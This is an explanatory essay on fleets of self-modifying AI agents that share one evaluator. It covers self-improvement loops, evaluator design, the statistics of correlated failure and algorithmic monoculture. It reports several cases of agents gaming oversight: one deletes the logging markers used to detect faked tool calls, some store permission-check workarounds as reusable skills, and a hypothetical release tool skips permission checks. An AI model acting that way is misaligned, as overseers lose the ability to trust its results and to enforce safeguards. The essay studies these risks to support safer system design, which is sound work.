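# Fleets of self-modifying AI agents that share one evaluator: monoculture, shared priors and correlated failure

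## Self-modifying agents, their evaluator and the fleet

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks. The model reads files, runs commands, calls other software, and uses the results to choose its next step. Most agents are the same after a task as before it, but a self-modifying agent can change its own code, prompts, memory, skills or weights and keep the change for later tasks. The agent's evaluator, which can be a set of tests, another model or a person, determines which changes stay.

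Companies that can run thousands of agents rarely run just one. A fleet is a large group of agents that started as copies of one agent and run at the same time. Its members share an origin, and if the same evaluator also approved every change to them, they may fail together. A safety result that holds for each member may then not hold for the fleet as a whole.

### What an agent can change in itself

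An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the scaffold or harness: the instructions, the tools, the stored notes, and the code that decides what happens in what order. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, sort the changeable parts into four groups. An agent can retrain the model's weights on data it generated itself, or edit text that the model reads, such as prompts and memories. It can also write new tools and skills, which are pieces of code or instructions that it stores for later use, or rewrite the workflow code that connects the other parts. Most of the systems described below rewrite the scaffold and leave the weights alone, partly because text is easy to restore to an earlier version, whereas a weight update is hard to reverse precisely. Some do this in the middle of a task, such as Live-SWE-agent,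 which reworks its own tools while fixing software and is listed in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

Self-modification matters for safety because the changes persist. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, illustrate this with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and retains nothing. The other stores it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses the skill again in later work, after the original problem is gone.

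### Propose, evaluate, keep, reuse

The idea of self-modifying agents is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged such proofs impossible in practice and used a test instead.

The system starts from one simple coding agent, a fixed language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In a typical round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A reasoning model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which the parent then writes into its own code to produce a child. The child attempts ten tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. If it does well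 enough, it attempts fifty more, and the strongest children go on to 200 in all. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, but one with a low score is unlikely to be picked as a parent.

The modification rule is the procedure by which an agent proposes changes to itself and decides which to submit. The evaluator is the other half of the loop, and it may contribute more to the gains than the name "self-improvement" suggests. In one run of 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model throughout. The agents had acquired finer editing tools and a routine of making several attempts and letting a model choose among them. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalysed the public logs and then simulated runs in which edits help and hurt equally on average, so that only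 selection can raise the score. The median best score in the simulated runs was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. Selection would therefore have been enough to produce the gain without the agents having any insight into their own failures, although the simulation cannot rule out that such insight, or something else, contributed.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the designers wrote the step that turns a failure into an instruction for improvement, and agents could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor system, DGM-Hyperagents, that removed that limit. It combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites agents, in a single program. The meta agent can also rewrite itself, and its opening instruction is one line telling it to modify any part of the codebase.

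The meta agents started with almost nothing and wrote themselves performance trackers and a persistent memory. In one stored note, a meta agent recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. These habits transferred to other tasks. Within 50 rounds, meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced agents that graded mathematics solutions with a median accuracy of 63%, while the original meta agent typically made no progress. Part of that gain came from correcting the answer format, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong one. Still, the experiment shows that the modification rule can evolve and that an improved rule can work in a new domain.

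Even here, Zhang and colleagues fixed the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the method of picking parents. They did this for safety, to prevent agents from gaming their scores, and to keep runs comparable. Those are good reasons, but in a fleet, every copy still shares these fixed parts, however much it rewrites the rest.

### Kinds of evaluator

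An evaluator decides whether a proposed change stays. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark, which is easy to rerun but measures only performance on its own tasks. Many jobs have no answer key, so developers use a model as the judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing papers and proofs as well as code, in which the judges evolve alongside the agents. The system freezes one judge for a stretch of the search, then lets a challenger replace it only if the challenger does better on a held-out set of objective or human verdicts. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) combines a judge with tests. A separate gate agent checks each candidate for leaked answers and overstuffed prompts before the performance check.

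A benchmark score is also a noisy measurement, and a change that repairs some tasks can break others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a statistical rule that accepts a change only if the estimated gain on tasks that used to fail is large enough and the estimated shift on tasks that used to succeed is small enough, with a margin for sampling error. Under stated conditions, this bounds the chance of adopting a change that brings no overall gain in expected reward. The guarantee covers safety only as far as the reward measures it. In MOSS, a system for agents in everyday use, the user has to approve a change before it goes live.

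The strictest evaluators are proof checkers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, let an agent rewrite its whole method of proving theorems while a small protected program around it stays fixed. That program rechecks every proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify mathematics, regardless of what the agent reports about its own success. It also rejects proofs that use Lean's placeholders for missing steps. With proofs checked this way, the share of held-out problems solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. But Lean checks only the proofs, so a rewritten agent could handle files or credentials recklessly and still produce valid mathematics.

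Whatever its kind, the evaluator has to be separate from the model that proposes the changes. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which presents a design for robots and software agents, explains that if the proposing model can influence the verifier, the verifier ends up confirming that model's errors. Evaluators that learn also need an outside standard. *VeriEvolve* (2026) notes that each of the recent systems of this sort it examines still validates an improved evaluator against a benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgment.

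All of these evaluators can make mistakes, and the mistake that matters most here is accepting an unsafe change. The false acceptance rate is the probability that the evaluator accepts a change, given that the change is unsafe. This differs from the share of accepted changes that are unsafe, which also depends on how often agents submit unsafe changes.

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an evaluator clearly accepted behavior it should have rejected. The agents tended to invent tool use, writing out the results of tests that had never run. Zhang and colleagues scored each agent on how well it avoided this, using a detector that relied on special markers in the log of real tool calls. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. One agent deleted the code that logged the markers, against its instructions, and reached a perfect score after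 two modifications. It still invented tool use, but the detector could no longer find it. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, which gamed the detector in this way more often when the code was visible.

### Copies and what they have in common

Large groups of agents with common parts are already in use. OpenAI's *How iFood scales coding agents across 15,000 repositories* describes a platform that the Brazilian delivery company iFood uses to run coding agents across more than 15,000 code repositories. The platform has completed over 25,000 runs, all on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every result has to fit a predefined format. *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness*, from the email-security company Abnormal AI, gives that average for 29 September to 28 October 2026. Abnormal AI's agents draw their tools from one catalogue, so an improvement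 to a tool reaches every agent that uses it, and a fault would too. Neither company describes agents that rewrite themselves, but software for building such agents is also available. Lin and colleagues tested two open-source frameworks for self-evolving agents, OpenClaw and Hermes.

Copies of an agent can share the model that proposes changes, the evaluator that approves them, and a store of lessons. Agents can also share one of these without the others. For example, two companies can license the same model but write their own tests, and agents built on different models can use the same test suite or store of lessons.

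Copies of an agent that share a model tend to interpret a failure the same way and try the same repair, good or bad. A gap in their shared evaluator can let through a bad change from any copy. A shared store of lessons, such as the pooled record of helpful and harmful changes in *MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), can spread a mistake when one agent records it and others adopt it.

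These routes can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Gong and colleagues warn that similar failures in several descendants do not establish that one passed the failure to another. Suppose forty copies have the same dangerous tool. Closing the common store would have stopped the spread if one copy created the tool and the rest got it from the store, but would have changed nothing if the model produced the tool independently in all forty copies and the evaluator passed it each time.

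### Drift without independence

The copies start out identical. If the operator installs every accepted change on all of them, they stay identical, and a bad change reaches every copy at once. If each copy keeps only its own accepted changes, they drift apart, and after some months their tools may be quite different.

The differences between the agents provide some diversity, but independence is a stricter condition. Two agents fail independently only if learning that one has failed doesn't change the estimated probability that the other has failed too. If they share a modification rule and an evaluator, one agent's failure is evidence about the other, because it shows that the rule can propose the bad change and the evaluator can pass it.

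In a small example from the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, three different failures early in one run led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The failures came from two code repositories and two parent agents. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that agents in the archive implemented this idea of finer-grained editing in different ways, with very different results.

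Three proposals from one run are weak evidence, but He's wider count of 145 modifications points the same way. Twelve of the edits repaired the particular failure shown to the system, compared with about 16 expected if that failure had made no difference to the edit. Different experience therefore had no detectable effect on which failure got fixed. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine explicitly calls for general improvements, which blurs any link to a particular failure. In a separate experiment with a small model, Qwen3-4B, feedback on the target failure raised the repair rate for that failure by 20 percentage points. Experience can steer an agent's changes, but it would be unwise to rely on it to make a fleet diverse.

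The shared evaluator further reduces variation among the copies. However differently they develop, every change they keep has passed the same check, so flaws it doesn't detect can persist in any of them.

### A thousand coding agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one coding agent. Each copy maintains one service, such as payments, logins or the search index. It fixes bugs, releases updates and watches the logs. It also rewrites the tools it uses for these jobs, but its underlying language model stays the same. Before a copy can use a rewritten tool, an evaluator must test the tool on a set of tasks and accept it. All 1,000 copies use the same evaluator. Each copy keeps its own accepted changes, and at first the copies have no shared store of lessons.

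Now one copy rewrites its release tool so that when a permission check blocks a release, the tool skips the check. The test tasks include only releases that should go through, so the new version passes, and it is faster than the old one. If this happens on a single service, something goes out that should not have, and an engineer rolls it back. But the other 999 copies run on the same model, face the same permission checks, and submit their tools to the same test tasks, so many of them could make the same change. The services also depend on one another, since customers cannot pay if they cannot log in. The company can do without almost any one service for an hour, but it has no plan for losing several hundred in the same hour.

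## Correlated failure and a fleet's worst case

The chance of losing several hundred services at once depends on how often each agent fails and how much the failures overlap. Tests on a single agent can show how often it fails, but not whether the others would fail at the same time.

### The same average, different worst days

If each of the company's 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of taking its service down on a given day, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 a day. Correlation doesn't change this figure, because expected values add whether or not the failures are related.

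Correlated failures coincide more often than they would if each agent failed independently. If two agents each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p². The covariance is the excess over this value, P(both fail) − p². Dividing it by its largest possible value, p(1 − p), gives the correlation r, which is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail together. Once one agent has failed, the probability that the other fails too is p + r(1 − p). With p = 1% and r = 0.1, this is 10.9%, so even a seemingly weak correlation makes the second failure about eleven times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

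If the 1,000 agents fail independently, the chance of a day without any failure is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Nearly every day has between 2 and 20 failures, and the engineers get used to them. If the failures coincide fully, 99% of days pass without a failure, and on the remaining 1% all 1,000 agents fail. The fully correlated fleet has a 74% chance of getting through a 30-day month with no failures, so a short record can make the more dangerous fleet look like the better one.

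For the cases in between, the variance measures how widely the daily number of failures spreads around 10. The variance of a sum is the sum of the N individual variances, each p(1 − p), plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If every pair has the same correlation, the total is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

For independent agents the bracket equals 1, and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 3.1 failures. At r = 0.1 the bracket is 100.9 and the standard deviation is 31.6. Even r = 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in any one pair of agents, raises the standard deviation to 10.4, more than three times its value for independent agents.

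Dividing N by the same bracket gives the effective number of agents, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], which is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the N correlated ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) takes this measure from survey statistics, where people from one cluster tend to give similar answers. At r = 0.1, the company's 1,000 agents have an effective number of 9.9. A hundred agents would have 9.2, and no fleet could exceed 1/r = 10, a limit that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. Real correlations can be higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judge models, which left 2.2 effective votes.

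If agents fail independently, the share of a large fleet that fails on any one day stays close to 1%. If their failures have correlation r, the variance of that share levels off at p(1 − p)r as the fleet grows, rather than shrinking toward zero, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows for yes-or-no outcomes. At r = 0.1, the daily failure rate of a fleet of a million would still have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

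Even so, fleets with the same p and r can have different worst cases. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses a simple model in which all agents share one outcome with probability r and otherwise act independently. In this model, at r = 0.1, all 1,000 agents fail on about one day in 1,000. Suppose instead that about one day in eleven is bad, each agent fails independently with probability 10.9% on a bad day, and nothing fails on other days. This gives the same p and r, and so the same mean and variance, but about 109 services fail on a bad day, and practically never more than 150.

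| How the 1,000 agents fail | r | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 3.1 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| One shared outcome on 10% of days | 0.1 | 31.6 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| Bad days only, at 10.9% each | 0.1 | 31.6 | 91% | practically zero |
| Always together | 1 | 99.5 | 99% | 1% |

A company that could handle 150 failures a day would be at little risk from the bad-day pattern but could not handle the shared outcome, even though the correlation is 0.1 in both cases.

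### Limits that hold for any dependence

However failures are correlated, the probability of at least one is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities. This is called the union bound. If each of 1,000 agents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of any failure would be at most 1%. If each agent had a 1% chance of failing, the sum would be 10, and the bound would be useless because no probability exceeds 1.

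The union bound also limits only the probability that at least one agent fails, but the company is worried about how many fail. Markov's inequality limits this using only the average, since the probability of k or more failures is at most Np/k. For 300 failures this is 10/300, or 3.3%. Under independence, the same probability is less than 10^-300. If the company measures the correlation and finds r = 0.1, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the mean, lowers the limit only to 1.2%. To lower it much further, the company has to know why its agents fail together.

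### One fault behind many failures

Agents can fail together because something they all depend on has gone wrong. Let Z stand for the state of the thing they share, and let F be 1 if an agent fails and 0 if it does not. The law of total covariance splits the covariance of two agents' failures into two terms:

Cov(F₁, F₂) = E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] + Cov(E[F₁ | Z], E[F₂ | Z]).

The term E[Cov(F₁, F₂ | Z)] is the average covariance that remains once Z is known. The other term arises because Z affects both agents' failure probabilities. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies the formula to groups of AI agents that vote on risky actions, and identifies this other term as the common-cause part. That term can be large even if the agents fail independently for any given value of Z.

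A case with two states shows where it comes from. Suppose a shared fault is active with probability q. An agent fails with probability a when the fault is active and b when it is not, independently of the other agents in both cases. Nothing then remains once Z is known, so the covariance is all common cause. An agent's conditional failure probability is a quantity that takes the value a with probability q and b otherwise, and it is the same quantity for both agents. Its covariance with itself is simply its variance:

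Cov(F₁, F₂) = q(1 − q)(a − b)².

Suppose the fault is active on 2% of days, with a = 40.2% and b = 0.2%. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, so a test of any one agent over many days would give the same result as before. But the correlation is now 0.32, and a given pair of agents fails on the same day 32 times as often as p² predicts. The company loses about two services on 49 days out of 50 and about 400 on the other day.

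The shared condition may stay the same from day to day. For example, the evaluator's tests either have a gap or they don't. If the operator can't tell which, much of each agent's estimated 1% may be the chance that the gap exists. All 1,000 agents share that chance, and watching the fleet for a year would not average it out.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Agents can also fail together when nothing they share is broken. The standard account comes from software engineering, where designers hoped to make flight-control and other critical systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in a NASA memorandum, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, that separate development does not make the failures independent.

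Their model starts from a population of programmers who could write the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of that population whose program would fail on x, in other words the difficulty of x. Now pick two programs at random, without letting one choice influence the other. On a particular input both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs this becomes the mean of θ², which always equals the square of the mean plus the variance:

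P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

The programs fail independently only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. In Eckhardt and Lee's coin example, two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

The gap is far wider when failures are rare. In one of their hypothetical populations, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of the programs to fail. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Two programs fail together about 145 times as often as p² predicts, although the correlation is only about 0.03. This ratio is roughly 1 + r/p when p is small, so a given correlation matters more when the programs are more reliable. Getting a majority vote's failure rate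 below one in a billion would take 5 programs if they failed independently, but 17 in this population.

Adding programs to a majority vote does not always make it more reliable. If more than half the population of programs fails on an input, a larger vote is more likely to fail on it. In another example, the system's failure rate was lowest at seven versions and then rose. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture such patterns, so their model keeps the whole distribution of difficulty.

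Their formula is an average over many ways of picking the programs, and a particular pair may fail on entirely different inputs. It also assumes that both programs receive the same input. This matters for the thousand coding agents, which look after different services and do different work on most days. If each received its own randomly chosen input, differences in difficulty between inputs would not make their failures correlated. The risk comes when a widely used library gets an awkward update and every agent has to deal with it the same afternoon.

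Agent-written programs have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), 48 programs produced 429 cases in which at least two failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) relates the correlation used above to question difficulty for copies of one model. If the copies answer the same question without communicating, then r = Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)], where θ is now the chance that a copy gets that question wrong. All of the correlation then comes from some questions being harder for the model than others.

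They tested this with 13 open models in teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent that had to answer before reasoning was right 34% of the time, while at least one agent in a team of 30 was right 54% of the time. Voting recovered almost none of that difference, because a vote among copies converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. A calculation that treated the copies' answers to any given question as independent predicted the votes' accuracy to within half a percentage point on average. When the agents made rough numerical estimates, errors shared by all the copies made up about 87% of the squared error, so averaging removed little of it.

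A shared evaluator can make difficulty more uneven. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* extends the Eckhardt-Lee model to programs that improve through debugging, and examines the trade-off between more reliable versions and less diverse ones. Suppose every input starts with a difficulty of 1%, so that failures are independent. The shared tests then remove every failure on 90% of inputs and leave the other 10% unchanged. An agent now fails on one input in 1,000, and two agents fail together on one in 100,000. Both rates are a tenth of what they were, but failures are no longer independent. Multiplying the two agents' new failure rates would predict one joint failure in a million inputs, which is ten times too low.

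### Backups and chains

Multiplying probabilities gives a figure that is too low or too high, depending on how the agents are connected. A set of backups fails only if all of them fail. With three agents that each fail 1% of the time, multiplication gives one in a million. The true figure can be as high as 1%, if all three always fail together. With the shared fault from the example above, which is active on 2% of days, the figure is 0.13%, which is 1,300 times the product.

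A chain works only if every agent in it works. If 100 agents each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all of them work on a given day is 37%. With the same shared fault the chance is 80%, and with full correlation it is 99%. Correlation helps here because the failures fall on the same few days. Lecture notes on reliability by Huseby and Dahl of the University of Oslo prove that when components' states are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence, assuming independence makes backups look more reliable than they are and chains less reliable.

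The coding fleet has both structures. A customer's purchase needs login, search and payment all to work, so on an average day correlation may increase the number of completed purchases. But recovery from a failure needs the rest of the company to keep working, including the agents that could take over or help with repairs. Those agents act as backups, so a calculation that gives a conservative estimate of completed purchases can greatly overestimate the chance of recovery.

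A majority vote lies between a chain and a set of backups, since it fails when more than half of its members fail. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested one in *More Agents, More Reliable?* by having three models read the official hazard codes of nine chemicals from saved web pages, a task with checkable answers. Over repeated runs, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 attempts, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 87, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 90. The majority vote failed once in 90. It protected against the weakest model's errors but was not clearly better than the best model, and nine chemicals are too few to settle the comparison.

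Their calculation also allows for failures of the component that combines the answers. If that component fails with probability v, and the agents outvote the right answer with probability m, the whole system fails with probability v + (1 − v)m. This probability cannot fall below v, however many agents vote. At v = 5%, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone. The same reasoning applies to any evaluator that a whole fleet depends on. Failures shared among the agents also limit reliability. If the other two agents fail whenever the strongest one does, the three together cannot be more reliable than the strongest alone.

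### A floor that adding agents does not lower

Banks and insurers have long known that a large portfolio averages out independent risks but not shared ones. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply this to fleets of AI agents. In their model, the harm from each agent has two parts. The first is independent of the other agents and has average μ. The second comes from a common shock, such as a fault in the underlying AI model. The shock occurs with probability s and adds harm M to the average agent.

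They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst cases, for example the worst 5%. Write t for the share of cases that count as worst, and assume the shock is no more frequent than that (s ≤ t). As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the harm per agent approaches

Ms/t + μ.

The result follows because, with enough agents, their separate harms average out to μ. That leaves two possible outcomes, μ without the shock and M + μ with it. The worst share t of cases contains every shock, so the shock adds M to a fraction s/t of them. The number of agents does not appear in the result. Without a common shock, the expected shortfall falls to μ, the ordinary average.

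In their numerical example, M = 1, μ = 0.15, s = 3% and t = 5%. Three-fifths of the worst cases include a shock, so the floor is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, against an overall average of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. The coding fleet with its shared fault also has a floor. On the worst 5% of days, an average of about 16% of the services fail, whether the company runs a thousand agents or a million. The floor applies to the share that fails, so the number of failed services still grows with the fleet.

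The theorem assumes a common shock. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and leave open how to estimate real ones, so their result is not evidence that such shocks are frequent or severe. It does show that adding equally exposed agents cannot lower the floor. An operator can lower it by making shocks rarer or less harmful, or by exposing fewer agents to them.

### Common cause, shared difficulty and contagion

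The failures described so far have two sources. One is a common cause, where a single fault reaches several agents directly. The other is shared difficulty, where nothing is broken but several agents meet an input that is hard for all of them. A third source is contagion, where an error or habit spreads from one agent to another through messages, records or shared memory. In the law of total covariance, Z can stand for a shared fault or a shared input. If Z includes all shared faults and inputs, any covariance that remains once Z is known points to contagion. In practice nobody has a complete Z, and some cases of each source are easy to misread.

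Components that look separate can share a hidden cause of failure. He and Yu describe two reviewers that must both approve an action and that get their information from different interfaces. If both interfaces read from the same database, one corrupted record is enough to mislead both reviewers, even though the separate interfaces suggest it would take two faults. The number of independent checks someone counts therefore depends on how far back they trace the reviewers' information.

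When many copies of one model fail on the same input, it is hard to tell whether the input is difficult or the model has a defect. All seven of Gemini's errors in the experiment by Tunctürk and colleagues came from a single chemical, on which it failed in most of its runs. In a fleet made only of Gemini copies, that chemical's page would have looked like a hard input, but GPT-5-mini read it correctly every time. The Eckhardt-Lee formula doesn't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the share of copies that fail. A second model would have helped with this page, but an input that every model gets wrong calls for a different kind of check.

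Interaction between agents can produce a common shock where there was none. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents with no shared model, prompt or tool, each of which adds to its own harm a fraction of the average harm among its peers. The fraction is 10% on ordinary days and 60% under stress, which occurs 3% of the time. The average harm per agent is then 0.17 on ordinary days and 0.38 under stress, and again no number of extra agents evens out this difference. The harm passes from agent to agent, as in contagion, but it rises and falls for the whole fleet at once because all the agents face the same stress. No experiment has yet tested the conjecture that AI agents depend on one another more under stress.

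Nagaraj and Lee point out that a hidden common factor, contagion and agents' responses to one another can all produce the same pattern in a fleet's overall failure count. An operator therefore can't identify the cause from the count alone and has to change something deliberately, such as by cutting the messages and shared records between randomly chosen groups of agents. If the groups still fail on the same days, they can fail together without passing anything to each other.

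## Monoculture: what uniformity costs and what it saves

A population is a monoculture if all its members rely on the same component, even if that component has never failed. An engineer can often identify a monoculture by reading configuration files, but needs a record of failures to establish that the agents' failures are correlated.

### Same agents, separate failures

Suppose 1,000 copies of one agent each process invoices from a different supplier, and their model misreads a date format that appears on one invoice in a hundred. The copies are a monoculture, but they fail at different times because the invoices with that format arrive at different times.

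Suppose three agents from three companies run on different models but set prices from the same feed of exchange rates. One misplaced decimal point in the feed would make all three wrong at the same time. The group is diverse in its models but a monoculture with respect to the feed, so calling a fleet a monoculture means little without naming the component its agents share.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that nominally different models can have the same weaknesses because developers trained them on similar data with similar methods. When agents built on such models check one another's work, their agreement on a shared mistake looks like confirmation. Researchers disagree about how strongly matching errors indicate a monoculture, since hard questions also produce matching errors.

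Agents that share a model don't necessarily all fail together. Nagaraj and Lee calculated how much capital an operator would need per agent to cover recoverable losses at the 99% level. In their model, the operator needs $2,245 for a single agent, $153 per agent for a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if all 256 share a base model. Sharing a base model therefore raises the fleet's capital requirement about fivefold, but the requirement per agent is still about a third of what a single agent needs.

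### From potatoes to operating systems

The term "monoculture" comes from farming. Irish farmers in the 1840s grew a single variety of potato, and one rot destroyed the crop. South American farmers grew hundreds of varieties, which no single disease was likely to wipe out. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied the argument to Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. They warned that the Nimda and Slammer worms had spread so fast because nearly every computer had the same vulnerabilities. They argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but not against an attack that exploits a flaw they all share. They recommended using more than one kind of system.

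A worm spreads from machine to machine by exploiting a weakness they share. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, added that popular products attract more attackers, and called the extra risk a "monoculture penalty".

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in the magazine feature *Monoculture* (2003) that diversity costs money. An airline standardises its fleet to make it cheaper to buy and maintain, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them.

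Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later accepted much of this. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he noted that the Storm worm reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. The computers ran the same software but had different firewalls, patches and antivirus programs. He also doubted that a little diversity helps much. A company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both, yet two is far fewer than the hundreds of varieties that protected the potato.

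The Storm worm example is only partly reassuring for a fleet of agents. Copies that work on different services run in different environments, which may keep a shared flaw from showing up everywhere. But the worm faced defences that other people had built independently, and a company that installs the same agent, tests and permissions a thousand times removes much of that variety.

### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

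All these arguments depend on a shock, such as a blight or a worm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate shared system can make a group worse off even without a shock and when it works exactly as intended.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but the firms see only noisy rankings. Each firm can make its own ranking or use an algorithm from an outside vendor. The two private rankings are equally accurate, and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

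The theorem rests on two conditions. One is that, between equally accurate rankings, the second firm to choose does better with an independent one. Let σ be the ranking the first firm used and π an independent ranking of the same accuracy. If σ and π have the same candidate on top, that candidate is gone, and the second firm gets a second choice from either list, worth the same on average. If the tops differ, π lets the second firm hire its own first choice, while σ would leave it with a second choice. The average gain from independence is therefore

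E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the top two candidates in π, and the last factor is 1 if the tops differ and 0 otherwise. The condition requires this gain to be positive. It isn't automatic, because a disagreement at the top is itself a sign that π₁ may be a mistake.

The other condition is that a firm choosing second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

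F(A) is the average value the first firm gets when it uses the algorithm, and F(H) is the average value it gets when it uses its own human ranking. S(A,H) is the average value the second firm gets when the first used the algorithm and the second uses its own ranking, and the other S terms are defined the same way. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its average payoff is half the sum of an F term and an S term.

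1. If the other firm uses its own ranking, adopting the algorithm always pays, because the algorithm is more accurate and still independent of the competitor's ranking.
2. If the other firm uses the algorithm, adopting it gives F(A) + S(A,A), and holding out gives F(H) + S(A,H). At equal accuracy, holding out is better, by the first condition. If the algorithm is almost perfect, adopting is better. Somewhere in between, the two sums are equal.
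3. At that point the two firms together get F(A) + S(A,A) = F(H) + S(A,H) if both adopt. If neither did, they would get F(H) + S(H,H), which is more, by the second condition.
4. A slightly more accurate algorithm makes adopting strictly better for each firm, whatever the other does, while the total stays below what private rankings would give.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all the traffic because every driver has a reason to use it.

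Suppose, for example, that one of three candidates is worth 1 and the other two are worth almost nothing. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each wrongly ordered pair divides a ranking's probability by a number φ. If φ is 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the algorithm, a private ranking puts the good candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60.2% of the time.

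The difference arises when the first firm passes over the good candidate. A second firm with its own ranking then hires that candidate 73.0% of the time, compared with only 68.8% for a second firm using the shared list. The chance that either firm hires the good candidate is 0.571 + 0.429 × 0.730 = 88.4% with private rankings and 0.602 + 0.398 × 0.688 = 87.6% with the algorithm. The mixed cases give the rest of the payoffs.

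| A firm's average payoff | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Uses its own ranking | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Uses the algorithm | 0.463 | 0.438 |

In both columns the firm does better with the algorithm, so both firms adopt it and get 0.438 each. If neither had adopted it, each would have got 0.442.

The loss here is only about 1%. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also small. In a case with three firms, the payoff is 0.551 instead of 0.552, and in another with two firms, the loss is about 4%. Some models show no loss. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard way to generate noisy rankings, an independent ranking is worth exactly as much to the second firm as the shared one. With a different type of noise and 15 candidates, the shared ranking was slightly better than an independent one.

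Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that firms acting in their own interest together get at least half the best achievable total, for any number of firms and rankings. The proof assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the others stand. Without that condition, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

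The bound also assumes that no candidate has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had noted that when values can be negative, a shared algorithm can change the total value from positive to negative. An unsafe modification is worse than no modification, so the factor of two gives little assurance about a fleet that rewrites itself.

### Copies are not competitors

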